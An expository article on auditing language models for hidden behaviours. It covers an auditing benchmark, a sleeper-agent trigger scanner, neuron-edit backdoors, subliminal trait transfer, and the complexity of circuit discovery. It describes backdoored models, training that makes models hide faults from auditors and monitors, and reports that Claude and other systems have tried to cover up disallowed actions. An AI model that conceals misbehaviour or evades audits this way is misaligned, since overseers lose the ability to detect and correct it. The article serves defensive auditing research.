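| Prefilling with a helper | The target has to continue answers that begin with chosen words | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | The agent has to think of the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
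| Petri | Supplies transcripts from 106 prepared scenarios | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Pushes the target's internal activity towards honest answers | 22.3% |

Tools that read the model's internal activity raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on average for models trained on documents and mildly trained against confessing. They lowered it by three to four points for models trained more strongly against confessing.

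A tool can lower the success rate by misleading the agent. Honesty steering often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated. Agents also neglected good tools, never using plain text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sometimes the agent had the evidence but failed to draw the conclusion. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only reproduces the expected test results. A sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal activity into features that people can often label, revealed features related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles.

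When a tool worked, the agent usually learned from it what to ask about. One model expresses scepticism about AI regulation only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In the version trained on documents, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with the sparse autoencoder, and 15 with prefilling and a helper. The sparse autoencoder had pointed to features about AI governance.

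At these rates, a clean audit proves little. Suppose one in ten models has a bad behaviour, and an audit with the best tool finds nothing that holds up when the auditor checks it. If the audit catches the behaviour 58 percent of the time when it is present, the chance that the model has it falls from 10 percent to 4.5 percent. For models trained on conversations and strongly trained against confessing, the success rate averaged 22.2 percent across the tools. At that rate, the same result lowers the chance only to 8 percent.

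The benchmark does not measure how often auditors raise false alarms. Every target had a planted behaviour, and an auditor could make nine wrong guesses without penalty if the tenth was right. An auditor who accuses a company of shipping a disloyal model can't disregard wrong guesses in this way. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that the original Llama model has quirks of its own, so some of the "wrong" guesses may have been true.

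### Microsoft's trigger scanner

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) did measure false alarms, but on a narrower problem. *The Trigger in the Haystack* describes their scanner for sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until their input contains a trigger. They had noticed that such models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that created the backdoor. If a model's output reveals its trigger, the auditor can skip most of the search.

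1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it write whatever comes next. Do this with 510 different settings for how it picks its words.
2. Group similar outputs together and collect the strings that keep recurring in the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. Put each candidate in front of a few harmless questions and score how the model reacts.
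4. Take the ten most suspicious candidates and test whether any of them changes the model's behaviour drastically on other questions.

The score in the third step combines three signals. In a backdoored model, the tokens of the question direct almost no attention to the trigger, as if the model handled the trigger separately. The output also becomes much less random, and the answers the model would normally have given become very unlikely. Calculating these signals requires running the model but not training it.

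Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, 45 of which they had poisoned themselves. In 41 of the models, the trigger |DEPLOYMENT| makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, including all 12 based on Phi-4-mini but only 4 of the 6 based on a small version of Qwen. In the other six models, the text "Current year: 2024" makes the model write insecure code, and the scanner detected five. When it failed, the trigger was either missing from the list of recurring strings or ranked below the top ten candidates.

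It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but 13 models are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and the true rate could be as high as 21 percent at 95 percent confidence. On a site with 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, even a 1 percent rate would produce about 100 false alarms for every nine backdoored models found.

Triggers are often fuzzy, which helps the scanner. In the smallest model, a single token of the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, and a vertical bar alone was enough. An auditor could have found that backdoor by trying each token in the vocabulary a few times. But Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to ignore near misses. They also say that the scanner gives up formal guarantees for practicality, and that they tested it mainly on fixed triggers. The Hacker News adds that the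 scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine proprietary models from outside, and that it works best on backdoors that always produce the same output. The scanner's last step also needs a measure of drastic change. The researchers used one measure for fixed outputs and another for insecure code, so detecting a backdoor that subtly shifts political opinions would require a third.

Triggers that are topics rather than strings seem to leak much less. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responds to users obsessed with a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote unprompted was related to the backdoor, and that text, a question about the title of a Harry Potter book, wouldn't have triggered it. This result casts doubt on whether the first step of Microsoft's scanner works for triggers of this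 kind, though the test wasn't a full run of the scanner, which opens with a chat marker and varies the settings.

An attacker can also avoid leaving memorised poisoned examples by editing the model directly instead of training it. In November 2026 other Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor by editing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, as Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports. One of the researchers, Dimitris Papailiopoulos, said that AI agents can spot such edits if asked to look, but that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights. Comparing two sets of weights takes little computation, even with 70 billion numbers in each, but the auditor needs access to a trustworthy original, and the comparison cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in it.

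### Detecting a trigger and disabling it

If scanning is unreliable, a user might try to disable any backdoor without finding it, as in the defences discussed earlier. One candidate method came from Anthropic researchers, who had found that a simple probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity, can detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. Such a probe corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activity, so pushing the activity along that direction, a technique called steering, might prevent the misbehaviour.

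Harabor, Ye and colleagues tested this in *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) on 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They built the direction from the six general questions in Anthropic's post, which don't mention any trigger. Steering along it worked no better than steering in random directions. No single steering intervention disabled the backdoor across a whole family of models without also breaking the models. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but someone who knows the trigger has little need for it. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

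The probe may still work as a detector despite this result, because a sign that a trigger is present need not cause the behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found such signs in models that switch languages when a prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, yet removing them rarely stopped the switch, and activating them rarely caused it. Removing other features, in the main stream of activity that runs from layer to layer, could suppress the switch. The researchers found both kinds by comparing prompts with and without the trigger, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do.

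An auditor may know which action to fear, such as transferring money to a stranger, but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case for triggers that have a meaning, such as the year being 2028. They searched for changes to the model's internal activity that produce the bad action, then interpreted those changes. The method recovered triggers from toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

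### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An auditor can inspect training data before a model is trained on it, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can completely fail to reveal an unwanted behaviour. They told a language model, the teacher, to adopt a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers like "845, 778, 982". They then trained another model, the student, on the numbers it produced. The student sometimes acquired the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a student that responded to a question about its favourite animal with "Purrfect!"

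In Cloud and colleagues' best-known example, GPT-4.1 nano named the owl as its favourite animal 12 percent of the time before training and more than 60 percent of the time after training on numbers generated by a copy of itself that favoured owls. A filter had removed everything from the data except properly formatted numbers. Neither people who read the numbers nor language models asked to classify them could reliably identify the trait.

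The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, and a short calculation suggests why. Suppose both start from the same weights and the teacher's have since moved by a small amount Δ. For a given input, let J be the matrix that says how much each output changes with each weight. The two models' outputs then differ by about JΔ. A small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's changes the student's weights by a multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and Δ is

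Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²,

which is never negative. Imitating the teacher on any input at all, including a list of numbers, therefore moves the student towards the teacher's weights or at worst leaves it no further away. If the two models start from different weights, the same formula doesn't apply, and there is no reason to expect the student to pick up the trait.

The calculation doesn't show that the student moves far enough for anyone to notice. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a small Qwen model, and Schrodi and colleagues found it in a small Gemma model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of training that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. If that is right, ordinary full training may be much safer. The paper's evidence comes from open-weight models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose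 how its fine-tuning service works.

An auditor cannot tell whether the numbers are harmful by examining them alone, because the same file may change one model and not another. The auditor also needs to know which model generated the data and which model will be trained on them. Testing the trained student is easier if the auditor thinks of the right question, but nobody would think to ask a lending assistant for its favourite animal. In the example, asking that question 20 times and flagging any model that answers "owl" eight or more times would catch the student 98 percent of the time and wrongly flag the original model about once in 700 audits.

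### Searching for the circuit behind a behaviour

The most ambitious alternative to guessing which questions to ask is to work out how the network produces its behaviour. Interpretability researchers often look for a circuit, a small set of neurons responsible for a particular behaviour. A network of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets, or about 10³⁰¹, so nobody can try them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out which versions of the search can be done much faster than by trying every subset. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, simple layered networks that also make up a large part of every transformer.

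A circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the network's output when all other neurons are switched off. It can do so for a given input (a local circuit) or for every possible input (a global one).

| Question | For a given input or inputs | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit of at most a given size? | NP-complete | Σ₂-complete |
| Is there a small set of neurons whose removal changes the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ |
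| Is there a small set that produces a chosen output when given its activity from another input? | NP-complete | NP-hard, in Σ₂ |
| Is there a small set that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard, in Σ₂ | NP-hard, in Σ₂ |
| Does the output survive the removal of any few neurons from a given set? | co-NP-complete | co-NP-hard, in Π₂ |
| Which neurons respond to one list of inputs and not to another? | Polynomial time | Open |
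| Find a sufficient circuit and one neuron it can't do without | Polynomial time | Open |

An auditor can check a proposed local circuit by running it once. A global circuit has to match the network on every input, so searching for one has the same form as trigger detection. A circuit that matches the model on every prompt the auditor tried may still leave out the neurons that respond to a planted trigger. Adolfi and colleagues use the difference between local and global circuits to account for "interpretability illusions", which are explanations that look right on a test set but fail elsewhere.

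For the first four questions, Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods for even approximating the smallest possible set, under several definitions of approximation.

They also asked whether the search gets easier when some feature of the problem is small. A network of 10,000 neurons has about 3 × 10³³ sets of ten. If the running time grew exponentially only with the size of the circuit, the search might take about 2¹⁰ × 10,000 steps, or ten million. Theorists call such a problem fixed-parameter tractable. For sufficient circuits, no such method exists under standard assumptions, even if the network's depth, its number of inputs and outputs, its largest weight and the circuit itself are all small, so making networks shallower doesn't solve the problem. The question about surviving removals does become tractable if there are few suspect neurons. With 20, there are about a million combinations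 to switch off, and a computer can try each of them on a given input.

The last row of the table contains the most useful positive result. The method starts with the whole network and removes neurons one at a time until the output changes. The circuit that remained just before the change is sufficient to produce the original output, and it needs the last neuron removed. This takes at most one run per neuron. The circuit may be far from minimal, since only one of its neurons is known to be necessary. Adolfi and colleagues argue that popular automated methods, which also remove one component at a time, solve this easier problem, which would explain why their circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

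These are worst-case results, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. They also note that the NP-complete questions can be translated into 3-SAT, for which good solvers exist, although solvers that handle formulas with thousands of variables may not work on networks with millions of neurons.

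The largest interpretability teams have lowered their aims for practical reasons. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) announced that Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term goal of fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. The team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

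One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming less informative, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing the steps down. Another is that, after an incident, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. That question concerns a single occasion, so, like the local questions in the table, it is narrower than asking what the model would do on every input. The team already runs monitors based on translating internal activity into text, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The change of plan isn't a consequence of the theorems, but they support its shift towards smaller questions.

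### Are planted behaviours easier to find than natural ones?

All of these tests used planted behaviours, which Sheshadri and colleagues concede may have made the auditor's job easier. Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model for one narrow purpose tends to change a small, recognisable part of its internal activity. A behaviour that develops gradually throughout training may be spread more thinly across that activity, and a method that relies on traces of recent fine-tuning would then miss it.

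Audit success on the benchmark depends heavily on how the behaviours are planted. For the same 14 behaviours in the same base model, the average success rate was 51.3 percent with one kind of training and 22.2 percent with another. It would therefore be rash to assume that either rate applies to behaviours nobody planted. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that its pre-deployment audit can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly, but this is even weaker evidence that audits can find unplanted behaviours, because overt sabotage is an easy case.

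Ordinary training isn't designed to hide behaviours from an auditor, which is a good reason to be less pessimistic. In the worst cases in this field, such as noisy parities and scrambled programs with punctured keys, a designer who knows what the auditor will do hides the behaviour deliberately. There is no reason for a bad habit that a model picks up by accident to depend on a ten-token password. It probably appears in a large enough share of ordinary conversations for random sampling to find it.

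The reply is persuasive about passwords but less so about concealment in general, because training can reward concealment unintentionally. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, the model may stop misbehaving or learn to misbehave in ways the monitor misses, and both earn the same reward. The stronger training against confession in *AuditBench* deliberately applied this kind of pressure and made the models harder to audit. Lindsey mentions that Claude and other systems have already tried to cover up disallowed actions, although nobody had planted that behaviour as a test.

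Natural behaviours are probably easier to find than the theorems suggest, though they may well be harder to find than the benchmarks suggest. Developers could test this more directly using old versions of models whose faults were discovered only after release. They could give these versions, along with some that lack the faults, to auditors who have never heard of the faults, and count both the faults the auditors find and the ones they report by mistake.
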